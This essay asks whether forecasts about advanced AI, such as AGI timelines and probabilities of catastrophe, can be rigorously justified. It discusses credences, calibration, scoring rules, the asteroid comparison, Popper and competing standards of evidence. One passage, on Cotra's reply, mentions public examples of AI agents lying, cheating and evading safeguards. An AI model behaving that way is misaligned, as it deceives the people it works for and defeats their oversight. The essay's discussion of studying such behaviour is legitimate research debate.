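# Can forecasts about advanced AI be rigorously justified, or only made in good faith?

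## What it would take to justify a forecast about advanced AI

Forecasts about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) concern events that have no close precedent: machines matching people at most intellectual work, the changes that would follow, and the chance that those changes end in disaster. Researchers, company executives, professional forecasters and government advisers all make such forecasts, usually as a date or a probability. Others use them to choose careers, direct research money and write policy. The forecasts differ widely, and people also disagree about what kind of support a forecast needs before anyone should rely on it. Readers who expect the support behind an established scientific claim will reject most current forecasts. They can accept many more if they settle for the best estimate of an honest and careful person, but they then run some risk of mistaking guesses for findings.

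### What people forecast, and how far apart they are

The most familiar kind of forecast is an AI timeline, which predicts when AI will reach some level, either as a single date or as a probability for each date. The level is often "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most of what people do with their minds. Another is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

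The choice of what to forecast can change the predicted date by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND, cites a large 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to put the machines to work. Even when the definition stayed the same, changing the wording of the question shifted answers by ten to fifteen years.

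Some prominent claims about AGI don't say what would count as AGI. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that in September 2026 both Huang and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described AGI as already here, and that neither gave a definition or a test. The investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* ended its predictions in October with "AGI 2027", without defining the term. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone could mark that prediction right or wrong a year later, and contrasts it with the forecast from LEAP, a panel of experts and experienced forecasters. LEAP defines AGI as a system that beats the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times the human cost, and its median date is 2050. The two dates are 23 years apart, but because Benaich gave no definition, nobody can tell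 how much of the gap reflects different expectations about AI progress and how much reflects different meanings of "AGI".

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, defines the terms of his forecast. *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, an article in The Decoder, reports that he gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 in an interview. He defined it as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expected "full AGI", which would include feats such as devising new scientific theories, three to six years after minimal AGI. On 25 November 2026, according to the news site Digg, Legg raised the probability of minimal AGI arriving before 2028 to a provisional 65%.

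The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes detailed scenarios of AI development, had moved further two weeks earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather have only its automated researchers than the best human researchers and no AI. Their simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that fitted the latest evidence, gave a median of February 2027. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

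Another kind of forecast concerns how fast society will change once the technology exists, and here the best-known sceptics disagree with the AI Futures Project. On the same day, 10 November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that human and organisational change will limit the pace of transformation more than AI's capabilities will. They attach no probability to this claim, and they call the technology transformative. In July, Narayanan (2026) had written in *What will be left for us to work on?* that this view holds unless some discontinuity intervenes, such as AI that repeatedly improves itself. Even then, Narayanan argued, no milestone inside a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. A sceptic of this sort could therefore accept the AI Futures Project's date for the automated researcher and still reject its account of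 what happens next.

Forecasts of catastrophe differ by more than a factor of ten. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares a forecast it attributes to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, with one from an expert panel. Amodei's is a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, and the panel's is a 0.3% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The forecasts have different deadlines and describe different events. If "catastrophe" includes disasters short of extinction, as the word suggests, the real disagreement is wider than the gap between the figures.

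### Credences and reference classes

A number like Legg's 65% is a credence, a person's degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). Two people can hold different credences about the same event without either contradicting themselves. Forecasters arrive at credences by counting past cases, working from a theory, or using their judgement alone.

Counting requires a reference class, which is a set of past cases from which to estimate how often something happens. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky gives the example of a founder who announces that their start-up will be the next Google. Of the many start-ups, almost none have become anything like Google, so the founder needs good evidence to overcome a low starting probability. Karnofsky suspects that the common reaction to AI forecasts, that they are "too wild" to believe,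 comes from the same reasoning. A simple way of looking at the matter makes the event seem very unlikely, so the forecaster has to explain what is different this time.

Forecasts about AI are hard to justify because several starting points are available. A rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and takes every value of that chance as equally likely beforehand. After N years of failure, the probability of at least one success in the next m years is m / (N + m + 1). Suppose that people began trying to build AGI in 1956 and had failed for 65 years by the end of 2020. The chance of success by 2036 is then 16/82, or about 20%. If the attempt instead began with civilisation, 10,000 years ago, the chance drops to 16/10,017, or under 0.2%. Both calculations use the same rule and the same record of failure,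 but their answers differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, published a more careful forecast of this type, based only on the years of effort, the number of researchers and the amount of computing power. Karnofsky reports that its best guess was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, within a range of 1% to 18%. The arbitrary choice of starting date mattered less than in the simple rule, because a large share of all the research and computing ever devoted to the problem falls in the coming decades whichever date one chooses. The analyst still has to decide how hard AGI was likely to be before anyone tried to build it, and counting past cases doesn't settle that.

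### Calibration and scoring

One outcome cannot show that a credence between 0 and 1 was wrong. If minimal AGI does not appear before 2028, Legg can fairly reply that his 65% allowed for that. Many forecasts together can be checked for calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give 65% happen about 65% of the time, events they give 10% happen about 10% of the time, and so on. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful, since someone who always repeats the long-run frequency of rain will be well calibrated but won't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella tomorrow.

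Scoring rules also reward forecasters for telling likely events from unlikely ones. Let p be the probability a forecaster announces, and let o be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Two rules are standard:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Logarithmic score = −ln p if the event happens, and −ln(1 − p) if it does not

A lower score is better under both rules as written here. Legg's forecast gives a 65% chance that minimal AGI arrives before 2028. If it does, his Brier score is (0.65 − 1)² = 0.1225 and his logarithmic score is −ln 0.65 ≈ 0.43. If it does not, the scores are 0.65² = 0.4225 and −ln 0.35 ≈ 1.05. A forecast of 50% would score 0.25 and about 0.69 either way. Because Legg's forecast leans towards one side, he stands to lose more relative to a 50% forecast than he stands to gain.

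Under both rules, forecasters can expect their best score when they announce their real credence. Suppose a forecaster's real credence is q but they announce p. The Brier score they should expect is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term does not depend on p, and the first is smallest when p equals q, so exaggeration and false modesty both make the expected score worse. The expected logarithmic score also has its minimum at p = q.

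The two rules treat near-certainty very differently. The AI Futures Project's fastest model-based forecast, less than three months old at the time, had given a probability of under 4% that AI would speed up AI progress by a factor of at least 1.7 by November 2026. Lifland and his co-authors now infer a speed-up of 1.7 from measurements at Anthropic by the evaluation organisation METR. If that estimate is right (METR's own range for the total acceleration is broad, from 1.3 to 3), the forecast's Brier score is at least 0.92, close to the worst possible score of 1, and its logarithmic score is at least 3.2. If the probability had been ten times smaller, the Brier score would have risen only to 0.99, while the logarithmic score, which has no upper limit, would have risen to 5.5. This matters for rare disasters, where one person says 10% and another 0.3%. If the disaster happens, their Brier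 scores are 0.81 and 0.99, while their logarithmic scores are 2.3 and 5.8. If it does not happen, which is the only case in which anyone would be left to score a forecast of extinction, both Brier scores are 0.01 or less, and the rule barely separates the two forecasters.

A forecast can be scored only once its outcome is known, so forecasts for 2050 will not help anyone judge forecasters in 2026. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

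### Support, entitlement and action

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote on X that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. In the arguments that followed, people conflated three questions about that number.

One question about a forecast is whether the evidence supports it. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that the figure given for the probability of doom, or P(doom), sounds scientific but has no data behind it. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, described giving such a figure as making up a number. Their complaint is that the evidence doesn't show why the figure should be 10% rather than 1% or 40%.

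Whether Hubinger is entitled to state the number is a separate question. A doctor may properly tell a patient that an operation will probably succeed, based on long experience, without being able to prove it. Hubinger wrote "I personally think", which marks the figure as an opinion, but Shendruk worries that the audience hears an expert's measurement anyway. A speaker can be entitled to hold a credence and still mislead people by how they state it.

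A "no" to the first question does not settle whether other people may act on the number. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) says he does not know how worried to be, and that he agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety for that reason. He relays a calculation in the institute's favour: if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would exceed eight million (0.001 multiplied by the world's population). Any risk above 0.1% leaves room for that reduction, so the calculation does not depend on Hubinger's 10%. But it assumes that mathematicians can achieve the reduction, which is another forecast with no more data behind it than the first.

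Sarma and colleagues point out that a well-supported estimate that an event has a 20% chance of happening does little to help an official judge whether a given policy would change that chance. They also observe that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

### Two standards, and two ways to be justified

A forecast is rigorously justified when someone who knows the subject and starts out doubtful would be mistaken to remain unmoved by the support for it. That support can be relevant past cases, a theory that has survived testing, or a model validated against data.

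In good-faith inquiry, by contrast, the inquirer forms the best estimate they can from incomplete evidence and keeps the reasoning, guesswork and errors open to view. In 2021, Karnofsky defended forecasts of this kind as credible "even if they involve a lot of guesswork and aren't rock-solid". Sincerity alone does not meet this standard. The two sentences of Hubinger's that circulated are plainly sincere, but they don't show how Hubinger reached the figure. The AI Futures Project comes much closer in its update. It warns of possible modelling errors, asks for corrections, sets out several methods that give different dates, and discusses why its own model failed to anticipate the speed-up. A competent sceptic could read all of it and remain unconvinced, because most of the simpler methods extend a short recent trend, and one extends staff reports of their own productivity, which the project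 itself suspects are too optimistic.

Both standards, as stated so far, concern reasons that one person can state and another can examine. Philosophers disagree about whether justification always requires such reasons. Reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman developed in an influential 1979 paper, holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that tends to yield true beliefs. An experienced birdwatcher may identify a distant bird at a glance and nearly always be right, yet be unable to say which features they recognized. A reliabilist would consider the birdwatcher's belief justified. A philosopher who insists on accessible reasons would say that it isn't, or that its justification comes from the birdwatcher's knowledge of their past successes.

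The forecasting counterpart is warrant from practice, an entitlement to rely on a forecast because of how it was made or the maker's record, even though no argument establishes the forecast itself. Reliabilism has a well-known difficulty that is acute here, which is that any single judgement belongs to many types of process at once. Legg's 65% is a forecast by a laboratory's founder, a forecast about a new technology, and a forecast by Shane Legg about AGI, and these types may have very different rates of success. This is the reference-class problem applied to methods instead of events. Forecasters who are reliable on one subject also may not be reliable on another. Superforecasters, who are selected for their accuracy on short-range questions, underestimated the last 18 months of AI progress more than AI experts did (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated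 it*).

Laurence BonJour raised another objection in 1980. He imagined a clairvoyant whose powers are perfectly reliable but who has no reason to think so, and he thought it irrational for such a person to trust their visions. Even if he was wrong about the clairvoyant, people who hear a forecast need some evidence that the forecaster is reliable. For them, warrant from practice still depends on a record or some other ground for trusting the method.

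Different answers to these questions lead to four positions on the justification of AI forecasts. The demanding position holds that a forecast needs rigorous justification before it should influence public decisions. Defenders of the honest best guess reply that good-faith inquiry is enough to make a credence worth stating and using, since people who refuse to give a number still act on some view of the odds. Opponents of any single probability argue that the evidence is too thin to support one number, and that an honest person would instead hold an imprecise credence, which is a set of probabilities. The last view holds that no standard fits every case, and that the support a forecast needs depends on how it will be used and how much harm a mistake would do.

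## The case for a demanding standard

The best-known defence of a demanding standard is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. It appeared in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, then called AI Snake Oil. They object to governments relying on estimates of the probability that AI will wipe out humanity, but not to academics making such estimates or companies using them. They argue that a government, unlike an academic or a company, owes an explanation to the people whose freedom it restricts. They therefore ask how a forecaster could persuade a sceptic.

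### Three ways to persuade a sceptic

Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways to defend a forecast to a sceptic: induction from past cases, deduction from a theory and, when neither is available, a personal judgement that the sceptic has to take on trust.

Induction works well for car insurance, where an insurer can look up the accidents of similar drivers. The estimated risk depends on which drivers count as similar, but Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that it might vary by only 20% or so, which is good enough for setting a premium. Political events are harder. Narayanan and Kapoor quote Philip Tetlock, a leading researcher on forecasting, on the possibility in 2015 that Greece would leave the euro. A forecaster could class that event with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements, or forced changes of currency. Tetlock thinks such comparisons remain useful even for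 events as unusual as the collapse of the Soviet Union. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as comparisons for human extinction through AI. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that none of these helps with the main unknowns, which are whether anyone can build a superintelligent AI and whether they would lose control of it.

Deduction needs no past cases if the theory is good enough. In one of Conan Doyle's stories, Sherlock Holmes puts his chance of catching a suspect at exactly two in three. He can be so precise because he has worked out that the man is hunting for a jewel inside one of six busts of Napoleon, and the only uncertainty is which bust holds it. Nobody understands the development of AI that well. Some forecasters assume that AGI would need about as much computation as a human brain performs, and estimate how much that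 is. Narayanan and Kapoor consider both steps shaky, and neither concerns the loss of control.

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne model the catastrophe itself. They treat survival as a matter of several layers of protection, so that disaster strikes only if every layer fails. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that someone with no opinion about the layers should give disaster a higher probability than one might first suppose, because of how the layers relate to each other. If four layers each fail half the time, disaster strikes one time in sixteen when the failures are independent, but one time in two when a single weakness would defeat all four together. The arithmetic is sound in both cases, but someone still has to judge how often each layer fails and how closely the failures are linked.

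Narayanan and Kapoor think a hunch can support a forecast only if it draws on relevant past cases or a theory, even if the forecaster can't easily put these into words. As evidence they cite the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to change each other's minds. The median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures that look like zero on the published graph. In their written explanations, the participants mostly speculated about superintelligence much as anyone else does, and they hardly used quantitative models. Even with a credible model, someone would still have to guess how likely the model is to be wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor also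 think a good record on other questions wouldn't help, because nobody can measure skill at forecasting events this rare.

Shendruk fears that people hear such guesses as measurements, and they have good reason to. Valentine observes in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"* (2026) that most of the probabilities people encounter, such as the chance of rain or the odds of surviving surgery, come from a well-understood procedure. If a financial adviser put the chance of losing everything at 0.05% and later admitted that the figure was a guess, the client would be angry even if the guess was sincere.

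These arguments show that a forecaster can't persuade a sceptic, but the forecaster's own credence may still be reasonable. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) agrees that estimates of AI catastrophe have little empirical evidence behind them, but allows that expert judgement may be the best evidence available. No one can ever observe a past case of human extinction, so a sceptic who insisted on one could never be satisfied about any extinction risk, from AI or anything else. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore has to rest on the lack of a theory and of reasonably similar events.

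### The asteroid comparison

Extinction by asteroid would be just as unprecedented, yet Narayanan and Kapoor accept that scientists can estimate its probability. The estimate starts from small impacts, which are common. Peter Brown and colleagues (2002), in *The flux of small near-Earth objects colliding with the Earth*, used about 300 explosions in the atmosphere that satellites had recorded over eight and a half years. The bodies responsible were roughly 1 to 10 metres across. Their frequency follows a simple formula:

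N ≈ 3.7 × E^(−0.9)

Here E is the energy of an impact in kilotons of TNT, and N is the number of impacts per year with at least that energy. An impact with ten times the energy is about eight times rarer. The formula gives an impact of five kilotons or more about once a year, and one of ten megatons or more about once in a thousand years. Ten megatons is roughly the size of the explosion that flattened a Siberian forest in 1908.

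Physics supplies the energy of an asteroid too large for anyone to have seen one hit. A rocky body one kilometre across has a mass of about 1.6 × 10¹² kilograms. If it arrives at 20 kilometres per second, its kinetic energy (half the mass times the speed squared) is about 3 × 10²⁰ joules, or 75 million kilotons. Putting that into the formula gives:

N ≈ 3.7 × (75,000,000)^(−0.9) ≈ 0.0000003 per year

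That is about one impact every three million years, or about 1 chance in 30,000 per century. Scientists also need to know how large an impact must be to cause a global catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that data from nuclear weapons tests, with a few physical assumptions, show how much energy would raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. Most estimates put the threshold at a diameter of one or two kilometres.

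Astronomers can check the result against telescope surveys, which count the large asteroids directly. From these counts, they estimate that a one-kilometre body strikes about once every half a million years, roughly six times as often as the formula for small impacts predicts. A sixfold error is small for an extrapolation from a few kilotons to tens of millions of kilotons, and the surveys correct it. The tournament's estimates for AI differed by a factor of a hundred or more, and forecasters have no comparable way to check which were closer.

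The extrapolation works because large and small asteroids obey the same mechanics and do not respond to forecasts. AI depends on discoveries, companies and governments, and the people involved do respond. A reader who commented on the essay at AI as Normal Technology added that the asteroid figure describes what would happen if nobody intervened, which gives policymakers a baseline for judging whether to build defences. AI has no such baseline. Without human activity there would be no AI, and companies work on making their systems controllable anyway because customers want products that follow instructions. When someone gives a probability of doom, it is therefore unclear what they are assuming about efforts to prevent it.

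But asteroids are close to the most favourable case anyone could choose. Governments act on forecasts of wars, epidemics and banking crises with far weaker support, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the lack of a reference class is "a matter of degree, not kind". They think the evidence becomes too thin to use somewhere between a Greek exit from the euro and extinction by AI, but they don't say where.

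A forecaster can use this concession by splitting the question into parts. Past cases give some guidance on when AGI might arrive, as in Open Philanthropy's estimate of an 8% chance by 2036, even if they give none on whether people would then lose control of it. But if reasonable estimates of the first part differ by a factor of two and those of the second by a factor of a hundred, estimates of the combined risk can differ by a factor of two hundred. Splitting the question therefore helps more with forecasting AI timelines than with forecasting catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar distinction. They accept forecasts of AI milestones, such as scores on a capability test, if the forecaster defines the milestone clearly and it measures something that matters outside the test.

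### A modeller's norm

In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2025) applies a similar standard to models, writing that physicists "generally want models to have strong conceptual justifications or empirical validation" before making decisions based on them. In titotal's view, the model supporting *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027, had neither.

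The asteroid calculation has both a trusted theory and a record of accurate predictions, but this norm requires only one. Engineers trust a new bridge design before anyone has driven across the bridge because they trust the mechanics behind it. A weather service may trust a statistical model because it predicted past weather well, even if nobody can explain every term in it. The norm also allows people to build speculative models, which titotal considers a useful exercise. titotal's strongest objection is to people basing life decisions on them. In this respect the norm is stricter than Narayanan and Kapoor's, which does not cover private decisions.

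It helps forecasters little to reply that a good fit to existing data is weaker evidence than it seems when a forecast concerns new conditions. A model of AI progress could indeed match every year on record and still fail once AI systems do most of the research, because no year on record was like that. But if past data cannot refute such a model, they cannot support it either, so the model depends entirely on its conceptual justification, which is the part that experts dispute most.

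### Popper and the growth of knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper had a more general reason for doubt, which would apply even to forecasters with plenty of data. His book *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) opposes the idea that history follows laws that make it predictable. In the preface, he argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and that nobody can predict that growth by scientific methods. It follows that nobody can use those methods to predict the course of history, so far as it depends on new knowledge. Popper defended the second premise by arguing that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results, because any attempt would finish too late to count as a prediction.

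The argument is convincing for the content of discoveries. In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre imagined someone in the Stone Age who predicts the invention of the wheel. When asked what a wheel is, the predictor describes the rim, spokes and hub, and in doing so invents it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make the related point that people at the start of the industrial revolution could usefully have thought about what an industrial world would be like, but trying to predict electricity or computers would have been futile.

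Predicting the pace of progress doesn't require knowing what the discoveries will be. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, forecast that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for a decade. He later revised the rate to a doubling every two years, and the trend then lasted for decades, through many inventions he could not have described in advance. J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond tested this kind of extrapolation more widely in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016). For 53 technologies, they extended the cost trend from past dates and compared the results with what happened. The errors grew with the length of the forecast, but their statistical model described that growth well, so a forecaster could have said beforehand how large an error to expect. Their evidence covers only the costs of technologies that people had tracked for years.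 It does not show how to recognise the level of progress at which AI could replace a scientist.

At least one AI forecast shows the same contrast. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published an essay predicting how the years up to 2026 would go. Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" and say those about its social effects were mostly wrong, which Kokotajlo has conceded. A single essay that became famous partly because it did well is weak evidence of general skill, but it shows that someone can foresee technical progress without foreseeing its social effects.

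Popper also warned against mistaking a trend for a law. A trend can last for centuries, he wrote, and then change within a decade, because it depends on conditions that may not last. AI progress has depended on growing investment, more and better chips, and human researchers. It could speed up if AI systems take over the research, or slow down if investment or chip production stalls. A forecast based on the trend has to include a judgement about which conditions will last.

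Popper's main argument weakens forecasts of catastrophe more, because they depend on the content of future knowledge. Whether people keep control of very capable AI depends partly on whether someone finds a reliable way to do it, and trends in past progress can't show whether anyone will. But Popper's conclusion concerns prediction by scientific methods, so people can still hold a credence about whether someone will find a way to keep control.

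### Forecasts that little will change

Narayanan and Kapoor called the estimates unreliable, but also wrote that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. In a comment under the essay at AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander asked whether the uncertainty also undermines that second claim, since if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. Englander accepted their advice that governments should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but thought the policies should also help if the risk is high.

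Narayanan and Kapoor give part of an answer in a note to their essay. They say that the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom, so they set aside the ways forecasters might underestimate the risk. This principle may settle who has to argue first in a political debate, but it doesn't support the claim that restrictions would make matters worse, which is itself a forecast about existential risk.

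Another commenter at AI as Normal Technology, who put the risk of extinction from AI at perhaps 1 in 10,000, recalled an example that may come from the AI researcher Stuart Russell. Suppose people received a very reliable but vague message that aliens would reach Earth in 20 years. No reference class covers such an event, but it would be strange to carry on as if nothing had happened. Narayanan and Kapoor use aliens to make the opposite point. If they announced an 80% chance of a landing within ten years, everyone would ask for their evidence. In the first example, the message is evidence. The two sides disagree about whether recent progress in AI is more like the message or the unsupported announcement.

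Narayanan and Kapoor's own expectations for society need support too. In their 2025 guide at AI as Normal Technology, they say that people associated with *AI 2027* often ask them what the world will look like in 2027, and that they answer "pretty much like the world in 2025". They expect gradual change because of the histories of earlier technologies, which is induction from a reference class. The introduction to The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026), an interview with Narayanan, summarizes their case as the claim that AI is similar enough to past revolutionary technologies for people to have a road map. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes their conclusion, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that strict speed limits apply to its progress.

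A critic may ask why we can learn from electricity how fast AI will spread if we can learn nothing from the industrial revolution about losing control of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor can reasonably reply that the spread of a technology depends on companies, laws and habits, which are much the same as they were for earlier technologies. But that reply requires them to judge which resemblances matter, and they criticise other forecasters for doing the same.

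titotal is in a similar position. After declining to offer an alternative model because it would probably be just as shaky, titotal professes confidence that a "software-only singularity", meaning runaway progress driven by AI research on software alone, would not work. A reader who has accepted titotal's norm should want a justification for that as well.

### What else the standard would rule out

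Governments make grave decisions without a good reference class or a tested theory. Before the American raid on Osama bin Laden's compound in 2011, intelligence officers gave President Obama their judgements of the probability that bin Laden was there, which ranged from about 30% to 95%. If governments may use only probabilities that could change a competent sceptic's view, Obama should have disregarded all of these estimates.

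Narayanan and Kapoor can distinguish the bin Laden estimates from estimates of AI risk. They draw on a paper about confidence in intelligence estimates to say that AI risk estimates lack both a sound basis in evidence and a narrow range of reasonable opinion. The bin Laden estimates also lacked the narrow range, but they rested on months of surveillance of a real building. A government that ignored every estimate on which its experts disagreed could not make many ordinary strategic decisions. Requiring evidence about the matter at hand is more practical. That requirement still counts against the higher estimates of extinction risk from AI, though less so as evidence about the behaviour of AI systems accumulates.

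In *Science and speculation* (2026), a direct reply to the 2024 essay, the researcher Ajeya Cotra sympathises with the standard despite being deeply worried about existential risk from AI. Courts exclude hearsay even when it would help them find the truth, and science likewise has strict rules about what counts as established. These rules let people with different starting opinions agree on some facts. Cotra expects that relaxing them would be more likely to lead to vaccine bans than to careful regulation of AI.

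The drawback of a demanding standard is delay. The Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much human emissions of carbon dioxide would warm the Earth, and scientists reached something like a consensus roughly eighty years later. Cotra argues that AI may allow far less time. In 2025 METR published a randomised trial in which AI tools from early that year seemed to make experienced programmers slightly slower. When the researchers tried to test tools from late 2025, programmers did not want to risk having to do their normal work without AI, so they dropped out or changed the tasks they worked on, and the experiment no longer worked.

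Cotra's answer is to speed up the science. Researchers already have thousands of public examples of AI agents lying, cheating and evading safeguards, which nobody could study ten years ago. Cotra thinks scientists have a chance of agreeing on enough in time to justify serious technical standards, though on much weaker evidence than they have for climate change. A demanding standard of evidence is therefore most dangerous if AI advances faster than research on its risks, and whether it will is also a forecast.

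### Narayanan and Kapoor since 2024

In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor set out their wider view of AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They described AI as a powerful general-purpose technology comparable to electricity or the internet. According to a summary by the Austin ML Journal Club, also titled *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they still held that probabilities of AI risk have no basis comparable to the accident data used to set insurance prices. They recommended that policymakers make gathering evidence a goal in its own right.

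That September, Narayanan and Kapoor added in their guide that technical progress is more predictable than its social effects. They also argued that people put too much effort into prediction and too little into measuring the present, since even observers of the same events disagree about how fast AI is spreading.

They have also made forecasts with dates. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, written jointly with *AI 2027* authors, Kapoor (2025) expects AI to reach the top of existing performance tests by 2028 but to keep failing at some routine real-world tasks through at least 2029, unless strong AGI arrives first. This is consistent with the 2024 essay, which accepted forecasts of milestones.

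Their view of self-improving AI has changed more. In 2025 they wrote that their framework would hold even if AI improved its own design, because the main limits on its power lie outside the technology, and said this was why they hardly discussed the subject. By July 2026 Narayanan was treating self-improvement as a possible exception. In November Kapoor and colleagues put measuring progress towards it first on the research agenda of STABL, their new non-profit. They say most existing tests use tasks where success is easy to verify, and they plan regular tests on long, open-ended work, including AI research. In the first, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had written. The group intends to repeat the test as the models improve.

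They have kept their standard and are still unwilling to act on estimates of doom, but they now take one route to very fast progress more seriously and want to test it before relying on anyone's estimate of it. A positive result could strongly affect their policy views. In 2024 they discussed a forecast on the website Metaculus that gave a 96% chance of machines matching human intelligence before 2040. They agreed with the figure under the question's own definition, success in graduate exams, but thought that definition too weak to mean much for policy. They said that if they believed a forecast of real parity, they would support making a safe transition to AGI a global priority.

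## The case for an honest best guess

Someone can reject Narayanan and Kapoor's standard as too strict and still think that forecasts of radical change need stronger justification than ordinary ones. The philosopher Dan Williams gives a recent version of this objection in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026). He discusses the view that AI systems will soon do most of the work of improving AI, that superintelligence will quickly follow, and that it will transform the world shortly after it arrives. That would be the largest and fastest change in human history. Williams observes that crazy things rarely happen and that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence.

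Williams calls this "default scepticism" and does not think it settles the matter. He lists evidence against it, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, had announced that week. Still, he knows of no argument that refutes default scepticism, and he thinks the chance that it is right should weigh heavily on collective decisions. He thinks the best sceptical arguments dispute how fast and how far AI will change the world, but not the direction of change.

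Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, answered an earlier form of the objection in 2021. He had the same doubt at first and thought it reasonable. He then tried to identify the sources of the doubt, turned each into a starting probability, and asked how much evidence would be needed to overcome it.

### How much evidence is extraordinary?

Bayes' rule gives "extraordinary evidence" an exact meaning. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and new evidence changes them like this:

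odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. A claim that starts at a probability of 1 in 1,000 needs a ratio of 999 to reach even odds, while one that starts at 8% needs only 11.5. So nobody can say how strong the evidence must be without first choosing a starting probability, or prior.

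Karnofsky put the chance that this is the most important century in history at 15 to 30%. The least favorable prior he considers comes from counting centuries. If humanity lasts between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries, and only one can be the most important, the prior for any given century is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. Raising it to 15% would take a likelihood ratio of about 180 in the first case and almost 18,000 in the second.

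Karnofsky replies that this century shouldn't be treated as a random draw. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and civilisation went from its beginnings to computers and space probes in about 10,000 years. He thinks it reasonable to expect that people will found a stable galaxy-wide civilisation within the next thousand centuries. Each of those centuries would then have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of mattering most to that civilisation, which he admits is still about a hundred times too low for his conclusion. He also argues that economic growth can't continue at its present rate for more than another 80 centuries or so, which could narrow the gap. Someone who was sure that the decisive century falls before growth stops would start at roughly 1 in 80, and would need a ratio of only 14 to reach 15%. But these facts will be just as true of the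 next century, so they give no reason to favour this one.

Economic history is another reason for doubt. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries, whereas the AI Karnofsky has in mind, which could automate scientific and technological progress, might make it grow by 100% a year or more. This made him especially sceptical of dates up to 2036. Over the whole of history, however, growth has mostly accelerated, and an Open Philanthropy model that extends the acceleration reaches explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. Karnofsky uses the projection only to show that rapid growth isn't absurd. The model fits the industrial revolution badly, and economists disagree about whether growth accelerated steadily or just went through a few very different eras.

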